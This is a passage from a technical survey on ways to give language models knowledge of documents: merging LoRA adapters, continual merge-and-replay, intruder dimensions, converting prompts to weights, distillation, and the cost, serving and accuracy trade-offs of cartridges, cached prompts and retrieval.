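Merging several separately trained adapters makes any interference between them permanent. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, added four public adapters to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The merged model scored 10.5 points lower on school mathematics (GSM8K) and 18.3 points lower on programming (HumanEval). When the combined correction was added at half strength, both scores were within a standard error of the unmerged model's. These tests don't measure how much of the adapters'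 own training survived at half strength.

Aharon and colleagues found that some adapters shared online were made for a different version of the base model, and others barely changed the model. Including them made interference look about 10 points worse. Two of the four candidate adapters for Mistral-7B failed checks for these problems. An operator should run such checks before merging, since the merged weights contain no record of which adapters went into them.

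A better merging rule may not help much when the adapters store documents. For each question, Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues retrieved five documents and merged their adapters, using Qwen3-8B. Averaging, concatenation, TIES and DARE scored within about a point of one another on every set of questions, and all did badly. The researchers conclude that the problem lies in combining independently trained adapters at all.

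### Merging one adapter after another

When documents arrive one at a time, the operator can train a new adapter on each document and merge it before starting the next. Each adapter is then trained with the weights it will be merged into, but later training can overwrite what earlier adapters added.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, tested this over 100 rounds. In each round, Qwen3-4B-Base learned a new batch of 50 or 100 questions and answers through a rank-32 adapter on all seven matrices. They used three kinds of material: random strings of characters, invented facts, and real questions the model had failed to answer in five attempts. They did not train the model on old batches again.

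The model answered nearly every question correctly just after learning it. After all 100 rounds, it still answered these shares of all the questions:

| Method | Random strings | Invented facts | Real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter, trained throughout | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Merge and restart | 1.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| One adapter, with replay | 4.2% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Merge and restart, with replay | 16.6% | 32.4% | 48.2% |
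| Best combination of methods | 23.2% | 41.8% | 54.8% |

A model that retained only the last batch would score 1%, so merging alone preserved very little. For replay, the model from the previous round generates 300 examples from memory, and the new adapter trains on these alongside the new batch. The gain from merging and replay together was far larger than the sum of their separate gains.

The best combinations also penalized changes to important parameters or earlier output probabilities, but accuracy on a batch still dropped to half after another 19 to 44 batches, depending on the material. If an operator has kept the old self-study conversations, replaying those should work better than replaying the model's own recollections. Shepard's cartridge updates also failed without replay.

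The damage to other abilities may be the stronger objection. Before training, the model averaged 69.4% on four tests of mathematics and general knowledge. After training on 100 batches of invented facts, it averaged 26.8% with O-LoRA, a method that stores every old adapter and trains new ones to avoid the directions already in use. Merging did substantially worse. The experiment used a fairly high learning rate and very short answers, which may have increased the damage. It also tested the facts only in their original wording.

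### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, offer an explanation for some of this forgetting. Any matrix can be split into directions (singular vectors), each with a strength (its singular value). The strongest directions contribute most to the matrix's output. The researchers compared these directions before and after training. They call a direction in the trained matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity to every original direction is below a chosen threshold.

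LoRA produced many intruder dimensions among the ten strongest directions of each matrix, while full fine-tuning produced almost none. In Llama-2-7B, intruder dimensions appeared at ranks up to at least 256. To test whether they cause forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest one in each matrix. For a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics, reducing these dimensions to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse.

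These directions accumulate when adapters are merged one after another. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small model for classifying text, on six tasks in turn and merged the adapter after each one. Each task added its own intruder dimensions, and performance on earlier tasks declined faster than with full fine-tuning, fastest at the lowest ranks. This is consistent with the 100-batch experiment, in which merging did better than training one adapter throughout, because that experiment didn't include full fine-tuning and forgetting was severe in both of its versions without replay.

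Operators may be able to limit the problem before they merge. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) predicts how strong an adapter's correction can get in each layer before an intruder dimension appears. Limiting each layer's correction based on this prediction reduced forgetting by 62% on the most fragile model tested, with no loss in task performance. Neither work tested facts from documents.

### Why a cartridge has no fixed equivalent in the weights

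With a cartridge, a head outputs a mixture of $y_{\text{tokens}}$ and $y_{\text{prefix}}$, and the cartridge's share λ(*q*) depends on the query. A fixed change to the weight matrices can't reproduce this query-dependent mixture, as the case of a single-token prompt shows.

Without a cartridge, the token gets all the attention, so the output is the token's value, and changing the query or key matrix has no effect. Changing the value matrix does affect the output, but any matrix gives opposite outputs for opposite vectors *x* and −*x*.

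Now add a cartridge with one entry. Suppose the cartridge has a value of 10 and an exponential of 6, while the token *x* has a value of 4 and an exponential of 1.5. Then λ is 0.8 and the output is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.8. For −*x*, the token's query, key and value all change sign. The token's exponential is still 1.5, but the cartridge's becomes 1/6, so λ is 0.1 and the output is 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × 10 = −2.6. A value matrix that gave 8.8 for *x* would have to give −8.8 for −*x*. Adding a constant to the output could fit these two cases but generally not a third, since each query has its own λ.

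### Exact conversion in linearised attention

The obstacle is the exponential, together with the division that makes the shares add up to one. Some models use linearised attention, which in its simplest form has neither. The output is then

$$y=q^{\top}\Big(\sum_m \hat k_m\hat v_m^{\top}+\sum_j k_jv_j^{\top}\Big)$$

The first sum is the same for every query, so software can compute it once and discard the separate entries. With keys (1, 0) and (0, 2) and values 3 and 1, the sum is 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 2) = (3, 2). For the query (1, 1), this sum contributes 5, the same as the two entries together.

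Chen, Hu and colleagues used this to convert prompts, and proved that the model's existing weights can't hold the sum in general (*Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, 2024). If the user's tokens were all zeros, those weights would contribute nothing, but the prompt still would. The sum therefore has to be a new term in each attention layer. Versions of linearised attention that do divide need a second term for the divisor.

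A 12-layer model with linearised attention completed patterns from its prompt correctly 99.95% of the time. It did equally well after the conversion, with the prompt removed. With neither the prompt nor the conversion, it was correct 2.23% of the time. The same sum should work for a cartridge's entries. But the operator can remove the new term, so the result is closer to a fixed-size module than to a merge.

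The method is only approximate in ordinary attention. On GPT-2, removing the prompt changed the model's raw output scores by 16.56%. Replacing the prompt with the added terms still changed them by 9.17%.

### A different weight change for every token

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, approached the question from the other side and asked which weight change would have the same effect as a given context. Let *W* be the first MLP matrix of a layer, *a* the attention output for one token without the context, and δ the amount by which the context changes *a*. In a simplified layer, the smallest sufficient change is

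$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a$ gives $W\delta$, so $(W+\Delta W)\,a=W(a+\delta)$, exactly what the MLP would have received with the context present. $\Delta W$ has rank 1, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter. Layers in real transformers add each part's input to its output, so an exact match also requires changing a vector of constants. In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the outputs with the context and with the changed weights agreed to about one part in a million.

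However, both *a* and δ differ from token to token, so the model would need new weights for every token it processes. The result therefore describes what a context does but gives no way to merge it into the base model's weights.

Dherin and colleagues also collected up to 100 example queries for one context, computed the exact change for each and found the single fixed matrix that best fitted them all. Matrices fitted to more examples worked better on new queries. In principle, one matrix can exactly fit as many linearly independent examples as *a* has entries (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B), so the method should be judged on new queries. The experiment used a one-layer model and linear regression, so it did not test whether a matrix can store facts such as the figures in an annual report.

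### Training the knowledge into the base

The practical way to merge a cartridge is distillation. The model with cartridge *Z* is the teacher, and the student is the same model without it, whose weights θ can now change:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{x}\sum_{i}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(F_Z(\cdot\mid x_{<i})\,\|\,F_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<i})\big)$$

The student would also learn the cartridge's mistakes, so an operator who still has the self-study conversations should train on those directly. Either way, the student can be a LoRA adapter, which the operator adds to the weights and saves so it can be subtracted later. Caccia and colleagues' knowledge modules are adapters trained in much this way, and merging one at full precision would give the same answers as keeping it separate.

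No one seems to have published an experiment that distils a trained cartridge into a base model's weights. The best indication of what is possible is *Synthetic Mixed Training* (March 2026), which uses generated text to train knowledge from documents into a model. It appears to train all the weights, since it describes no adapter and its compute estimate counts every parameter.

Accuracy had levelled off with generated questions or documents alone, but it kept rising up to 700 million tokens with an equal mix of the two. The researchers suggest that questions teach the model how to recall facts, while documents supply more of the facts. In support of this, questions about patient records improved results on the QuALITY stories when combined with documents about those stories, though questions about the stories worked better.

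The final recipe also has the generator write each document with a particular question in mind, which makes the documents more varied. A tenth of the training data is ordinary web text, to limit forgetting. The researchers compared the trained models with the original ones using RAG, which put the eight best chunks in the prompt:

| Questions | Base model | Trained, no text in the prompt | Original with RAG | Trained with RAG |
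|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (265 stories and articles) | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2% | 65.3% | 69.7% |
| QuALITY | Qwen3-8B | 70.1% | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| LongHealth (400 patient documents) | Llama-3.1-8B | 71.2% | 70.0% | 80.3% |
| LongHealth | Qwen3-8B | 76.7% | 73.7% | 82.3% |
| FinanceBench (1,367 financial documents) | Llama-3.1-8B | 52.6% | 48.0% | 54.3% |
| FinanceBench | Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | 58.8% | 60.2% |

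Training beat RAG in five of six cases. This is impressive because one set of weights held a whole collection and nothing had to select the right document. Many of the best results for adapters and cartridges rely on oracle selection. On QuALITY, Llama came close to the 70.2% that Back and colleagues measured with the full text in the prompt, although the two groups worded their prompts differently. Results were mixed on financial documents, the most relevant test for an annual report, and the differences there were only five to seven answers out of 150.

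The recipe needs far more generated text than the original documents contain. By the paper's estimate, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model needs 142 times as many tokens to match RAG on QuALITY, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model needs 813 times as many. At the 8B ratio, AMD's report would need about 14 million generated tokens. Each training text should name the company and the document, because accuracy dropped in early tests when these labels were missing.

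The paper doesn't measure what the models forgot and leaves that problem for future work. This is a serious gap for anyone considering a permanent change. Ordinary full fine-tuning leaves no small correction to subtract, so the only way to undo it is to restore a saved copy of the original weights.

### Merging now, later or never

An operator with a growing collection can merge each adapter as soon as it is ready, keep modules separate and train their contents into the base together at some later date, or never merge:

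| | Merge each adapter now | Train in together later | Never merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Subtract the adapter, apart from rounding | Restore the saved original | Detach the module |
| Interference | Permanent; later merges overwrite earlier facts | Permanent; one run can balance all documents and general text | Only while modules are loaded |
| Cost | Almost nothing per merge, but a full-sized model for each customer | A large training run; remaining modules need retraining | Storage, selection and some delay for each question |

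Subtraction becomes less reliable after several merges. An operator can still subtract the third of ten adapters merged in sequence, but the seven later adapters were trained on weights that included it, and nobody knows how well they would work without it.

Merging an adapter immediately makes sense when it is the only one, every user needs it, and the model will not change again soon. A separate module is safer for AMD's report, because the company might restate a figure and next year's report will look much the same.

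Training documents together into the base weights makes most sense when the operator is replacing the base model anyway, because all the modules will need rebuilding. The operator could train documents that are stable and open to all users into the new weights and make modules only for the rest. This requires keeping the original documents. Before switching to the new model, the operator should test it on unrelated questions as well as on the documents.

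## Costs compared with long prompts and retrieval

A long prompt needs no preparation but takes a lot of compute to run, while a module uses most of its compute in training, before the first question. Whether a module saves compute overall depends on how often people ask about the document and what the operator would use instead. A saved KV cache or a search index already avoids much of the computation that a long prompt requires.

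For AMD's annual report and Llama-3.1-8B, the options compare roughly as follows:

| | Preparation | Storage | Reading or loading | Cache entries to attend to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text in the prompt | None | 0.4 MB | 10 s | 100,000 |
| Saved ordinary cache | One reading, 10 s | 13 GB | 0.5 s | 100,000 |
| Retrieval | Indexing | 0.4 MB and an index | 0.5 s | 10,000 |
| Cartridge, 2,048 entries | 4 GPU-hours | 268 MB | 0.01 s | 2,048 |
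| Adapter, rank 16 | Probably hours | 84 MB | 0.003 s | None |

The reading times are estimates, worked out below. The loading times assume a network link of 25 GB per second, the speed in *To Keep or Not to Keep* (2026). Solid-state drives are slower. *KVShareArena* (2026) cites a test that loaded one layer's cache for about 4,000 tokens in 16 milliseconds, or about 4 GB per second. At that speed, the report's full cache loads in about 3 seconds and the cartridge in about 0.06 seconds.

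### Making a module

Eyuboglu and colleagues needed about 30 minutes on a server with eight H100 processors, or four GPU-hours, to train a cartridge that matched the full text. They describe their code as unoptimised and suggest training at night, when servers are mostly idle. Shorter documents take less work. For texts averaging 1,000 to 12,000 tokens, Hardalov and colleagues generated 100 to 200 questions per document, and 10 to 20 passes through the data were often enough to reach 95% of the best accuracy.

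An adapter trained by self-study needs the same conversations as a cartridge, so it's unlikely to take much less compute to produce. A hypernetwork can produce an adapter in under a second, but loses much of the source text's detail.

Indexing a document for retrieval costs almost nothing by comparison. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) gives a price of $0.02 per million tokens for turning text into vectors, so converting AMD's report costs a fifth of a cent.

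### What a saved cache already does

An operator can compute an ordinary KV cache for a report in seconds, save it, and reuse it for every question. The saved cache gives exactly the answers that the full text would. Comparing cartridges with a system that rereads the whole report for every question therefore makes it easy to overstate their advantage.

An ordinary cache is valid only after the same preceding text, so, as *KV-Repurpose* (2026) points out, a server needs separate caches of one document for different system prompts or conversation histories. Putting the document at the start of every prompt solves this for one document but not for a changing selection of several.

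Size is the bigger problem. In an example from *KV-Repurpose*, which assumes 15 KB of cache per byte of text, storing caches for 0.2% of the English Wikipedia material that people view in a single day would take 1.7 TB.

*LoomKV* (2026) distinguishes between the limits of external storage and those of the processor's own memory. If external storage is too small, the server has to recompute caches. Adding more storage doesn't help once the processor's memory is full, because requests then have to wait even though their caches are ready.

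A cartridge therefore takes up far less of the processor's memory than a saved cache, so the server can handle more users at once. Decoding is also faster, because the model has less to fetch for each new token. A cartridge offers no further saving on processing the source text, since a saved cache already avoids repeating that step.

### A break-even example

*Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) writes the total cost of using a saved cache for *N* questions as

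$$C_{\text{make}}+\sigma sT+N\,(C_{\text{load}}+\beta s)$$

where *s* is the size of the cache, σ the price of storing a byte for a unit of time, *T* the storage time and β the cost of transferring a byte. For an ordinary cache, $C_{\text{make}}$ is one prefill. For a cartridge, it is the training. A cartridge of 2,048 entries makes *s* 49 times smaller, which reduces both storage and transfer.

Ignoring storage, the number of questions needed to break even is the cost of making the cartridge divided by the saving per question. *KVShareArena* applies the same rule to reading time. The calculation must also include the time taken to generate the answer, because that is when a cartridge is faster than a saved cache.

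Suppose a server with H100 processors runs Llama-3.1-8B and gives 200-token answers. Reading 100,000 tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, of which 1.6 × 10¹⁵ are for the weights and the rest for attention. At 40% of its peak speed, one H100 takes about 10 seconds to do this, and about half a second to read 10,000 tokens of retrieved text.

For the answers, scaling the decoding speeds that Eyuboglu and colleagues measured gives about 165 tokens per second with the report's full cache, 1,000 with the retrieved text and 5,000 with the cartridge. A 200-token answer then takes 1.2, 0.2 and 0.04 seconds of processor time. Training took 14,400 GPU-seconds, so the cartridge pays for itself after this many questions:

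| What the cartridge replaces | Reading or loading | Answering | Questions to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the report every time | 10 s | 1.2 s | 1,300 |
| A saved cache, fetched every time | 0.5 s | 1.2 s | 9,000 |
| A saved cache already on the processor | – | 1.2 s | 12,000 |
| Retrieval of 10,000 tokens | 0.5 s | 0.2 s | 22,000 |

Over a year of 250 working days, the first row comes to about five questions a day, the third to about 50, and the last to almost 90, which is a lot for one company's report.

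These numbers are rough. Longer answers favour the cartridge. With answers of 1,000 tokens, as from a model that reasons before replying, the break-even point against a saved cache on the processor falls to about 2,500 questions. Training on otherwise idle processors also lowers the break-even point.

The speeds were measured on full servers where every user has a different document. If several analysts ask about AMD at the same time, they can share one copy of the ordinary cache, so the cartridge saves less. If a figure is restated or the base model changes, the cartridge has to be trained again, and it takes a new round of queries to offset that training compute.

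Retrieval can also take longer than in the last row. Tang and colleagues cite a system that sends each question down one of three routes, which take 0.35, 3.08 and 27.18 seconds. It sent 38% of questions down the slowest, so the average was about 12 seconds. Compared with an agent that searches repeatedly, a cartridge could make up for its training much sooner, provided it answers as well.

The comparison is simpler for an operator who pays a provider by the token. In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, long prompts averaged about 248,000 tokens and cost about 12 cents per question. Retrieval used about 8,500 tokens and cost less than a tenth as much.

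### Serving many adapters at once

An ordinary server can handle a cartridge (a trained KV cache) like a short prompt. LoRA adapters take up no room in the context, but they are awkward to serve when different users need different adapters.

A server normally generates answers for many users in one batch. In each decoding step it fetches the base model's weights from memory once and applies them to one new token per user. If every user has a different adapter, the server also has to fetch each adapter's matrices, and uses them for only a single token. For the matrix *A*, the number of arithmetic operations per byte fetched is

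$$\frac{1}{1/r+1/b+1/d}$$

where *r* is the rank, *d* the length of the input vector and *b* the number of tokens that use the adapter in that step. With rank 16, *d* = 4,096 and a single token, this comes to 0.94. An H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so it spends nearly all of that time waiting. Reading a prompt is easier, because one fetch serves all the prompt's tokens. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) adds that a server reads only a few prompts at a time and knows their lengths in advance, so it can fetch the adapters early. It can't know how long an answer will be.

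Two systems from 2023, Punica and S-LoRA, made serving many adapters practical. Punica sorts the tokens in a batch by adapter and computes all the adapters' small matrix products in one specialised operation, while the base model's part runs for the whole batch. S-LoRA keeps most adapters in the server's main memory and loads those needed for current requests onto the GPU. According to *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026), S-LoRA manages adapters and KV caches in one shared pool and supports thousands of adapters. vLLM now builds on ideas from both systems.

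There is still a cost. In November 2026, *LoRazor* (2026) found that vLLM's throughput falls as requests use more different adapters.

*PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying the adapter only while the model reads the prompt and dropping it before the answer begins. The adapter can still influence the answer through the keys and values it leaves in the cache. With 512 adapters on Llama-3.1-70B, this gave 1.87 times the throughput of ordinary LoRA in vLLM. The adapters had rank 1 and would have been only about 5 MB each on an 8B model, so the many small extra operations probably slow the server more than the volume of data does.

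After training on instructions, prompt-only adapters had a higher loss than ordinary adapters, but raising their rank made up for this with little effect on speed. Overall, there was no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of adapter in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following scores. After reinforcement learning, prompt-only adapters scored about 2 points lower on average.

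None of these tests involved a stored document, and the method may work poorly for that use. If the model has to write AMD's revenue in the middle of a sentence, an ordinary adapter can supply the digits at that point, but a prompt-only adapter must have already put them in the cache while the model was reading the question.

*LoRazor* stops running adapters partway through the answer, which gave 2.55 times vLLM's throughput on a Llama model and 3.02 times on a Mistral model with 128 adapters. The model might therefore generate a figure in the last sentence of a long answer without the adapter that stores it.

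*EpiLoRA* (2026) keeps the adapters running throughout and builds their calculations into the base model's matrix multiplications, for models stored in 8 or 4 bits. With 32 users on different rank-64 adapters, the gain over vLLM's best set-up was 5–9% on most combinations of model and processor. This gain is smaller, but the method is safer for stored facts because the adapters stay on throughout.

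Questions that need several documents can add a further delay, because the server has to combine adapters before it can answer. Yang and colleagues timed this step on an H200 GPU, using adapters that SHINE generated for Qwen3-8B. Combining two adapters with TIES took 0.18 seconds, and combining twenty took 1.7 seconds. Their own method took about 0.04 seconds in both cases.

Lanpouthakoun and colleagues expect the throughput of cartridges to fall between that of ordinary and prompt-only adapters, because the model has to attend to the extra entries, but they did not measure it.

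### What the accuracy is worth

Models usually answer best when the full text is in the prompt. Tang and colleagues report that long prompts beat retrieval by 3.6–13.1% on average in tests comparing the two. In those tests, the text fitted in the prompt and the evidence was a sentence or two long.

Back and colleagues compared adapters with both in a case study on long texts. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were:

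| Set-up | NarrativeQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| No text, no adapter | 13.1 | 32.0% |
| One adapter | 27.1 | 42.4% |
| Retrieval | 29.2 | 63.8% |
| Retrieval and three adapters | 35.6 | 60.3% |
| Full text | 33.8 | 70.2% |
| Full text and one adapter | 35.4 | 64.1% |
| Full text and three adapters | 38.8 | 69.2% |

One adapter came within about 2 points of retrieval on NarrativeQA. It was more than 20 points behind on QuALITY, so replacing retrieval with an adapter would not be worthwhile there, however few resources the adapter used.

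Adding three adapters to text helped on NarrativeQA, but on QuALITY every combination of adapters and text in the table did worse than the same text alone. This may be because QuALITY's multiple-choice questions don't reward phrasing an answer in the expected style, although Qwen3-8B did gain from three adapters on QuALITY.

Another test used 20 texts of more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of the annual report. Qwen3-8B scored 24.4 with one adapter, 30.9 with the full text, 32.8 with retrieval and 34.9 with the full text and three adapters. A second test at this length, on 30 documents, provides little evidence because the model got only 20% of the multiple-choice questions right even with the full text in its prompt.

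In a timing test with 30 questions about one story, the model answered faster with adapters than with the full text. But in the full-text runs it reread the story for every question, so the test doesn't show that adapters would be faster than a saved cache. Loading adapters from disk for each question also proved slow, so an operator should keep them in the processor's memory if possible.

The accuracy of cartridges varies widely between research groups. On patient records, Eyuboglu and colleagues' cartridges were as accurate as the full text, and Hardalov and colleagues' came within about 6 points of it. Shepard's cartridges, tested on records from the same benchmark, were 23.0 to 29.5 points below the full text at his main cartridge size. His best size was 11.4 points below and compressed the records only 1.3 times, so it saved hardly anything to offset the training. An operator should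 therefore check a new cartridge against the full text before relying on the break-even figures above.

### An adapter beside a shortened cache

An operator can also combine the two kinds of storage by keeping a small part of the document's cache and letting an adapter supply the rest. In *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested when this is worthwhile. They trained a rank-16 adapter on the MLP matrices for each of 20 stories and 20 patient records, using questions and answers that the base model had written. Then they deleted between 80% and all of the document's cache entries, starting with the least important, and measured how much the adapter improved the answers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B.

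The adapter added little when the cache was intact or lightly cut, and it sometimes made results worse on the stories. With no cache left, it added about 13 points of word overlap on the stories and 15 to 21 on the patient records. With 99% of the cache deleted, leaving about 160 tokens of a story or 111 of a patient record, the gain was about half as large as with no cache.

The adapter worked best when it was off while the model read the document and on while it answered. With 99% or 99.5% of the entries deleted, this setup beat the base model by 7 to 11 points on the stories and 13 to 17 on the patient records. Leaving the adapter on throughout was usually worse, though the two were about equal with Qwen on the patient records. It made little difference which entries the software kept, so the problem seems to be the keys and values that the adapter produces. This is plausible because the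 adapter's training examples never contained the document itself.

In practice, the operator can compute a document's cache once without any adapter, then switch the adapter on for the answer without running the prefill again. The result is also evidence against using prompt-only adapters for documents, although Zuo and colleagues did not test PreFT's exact arrangement.

The comparison leaves out the adapter's own memory use. On Llama-3.1-8B, such an adapter occupies about 57 MB, enough to add some 430 entries to a cache of 160. A fair test would give the base model those extra entries or a cartridge of the same total size. The comparison also always loaded the right adapter. Zuo and colleagues say that the full text or retrieval may be preferable for a single question when plenty of memory is available.

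### Which to choose

Regardless of cost or accuracy, someone who has to show where an answer came from needs the source text, because a module holds no passages to cite. Laguna and colleagues found that models with cartridges invented quotations. Text is also better when exact wording or figures matter, and it slightly outperformed retrieved cartridges on support notes and company reports.

| Situation | First choice | Reason |
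|---|---|---|
| Stable text, few questions | Full text, with its cache saved for further questions | Training would never pay for itself |
| Stable text, thousands of questions, general understanding | Cartridge, tested against the full text | Many users fit on one processor |
| Stable text, thousands of questions, exact figures | Saved cache of the full text, or retrieval if memory is short | Short cartridges lose figures from tables |
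| Text that changes often | Retrieval | The operator replaces a passage instead of training again |
| Collection too large for a prompt | Retrieval | Indexing is cheap, and several modules can interfere |
| Answers must cite their source | Retrieval or full text | The user can check the passage |
| Very little memory for the cache | Cartridge, or an adapter with a shortened cache | An adapter helps most when little of the text is left |
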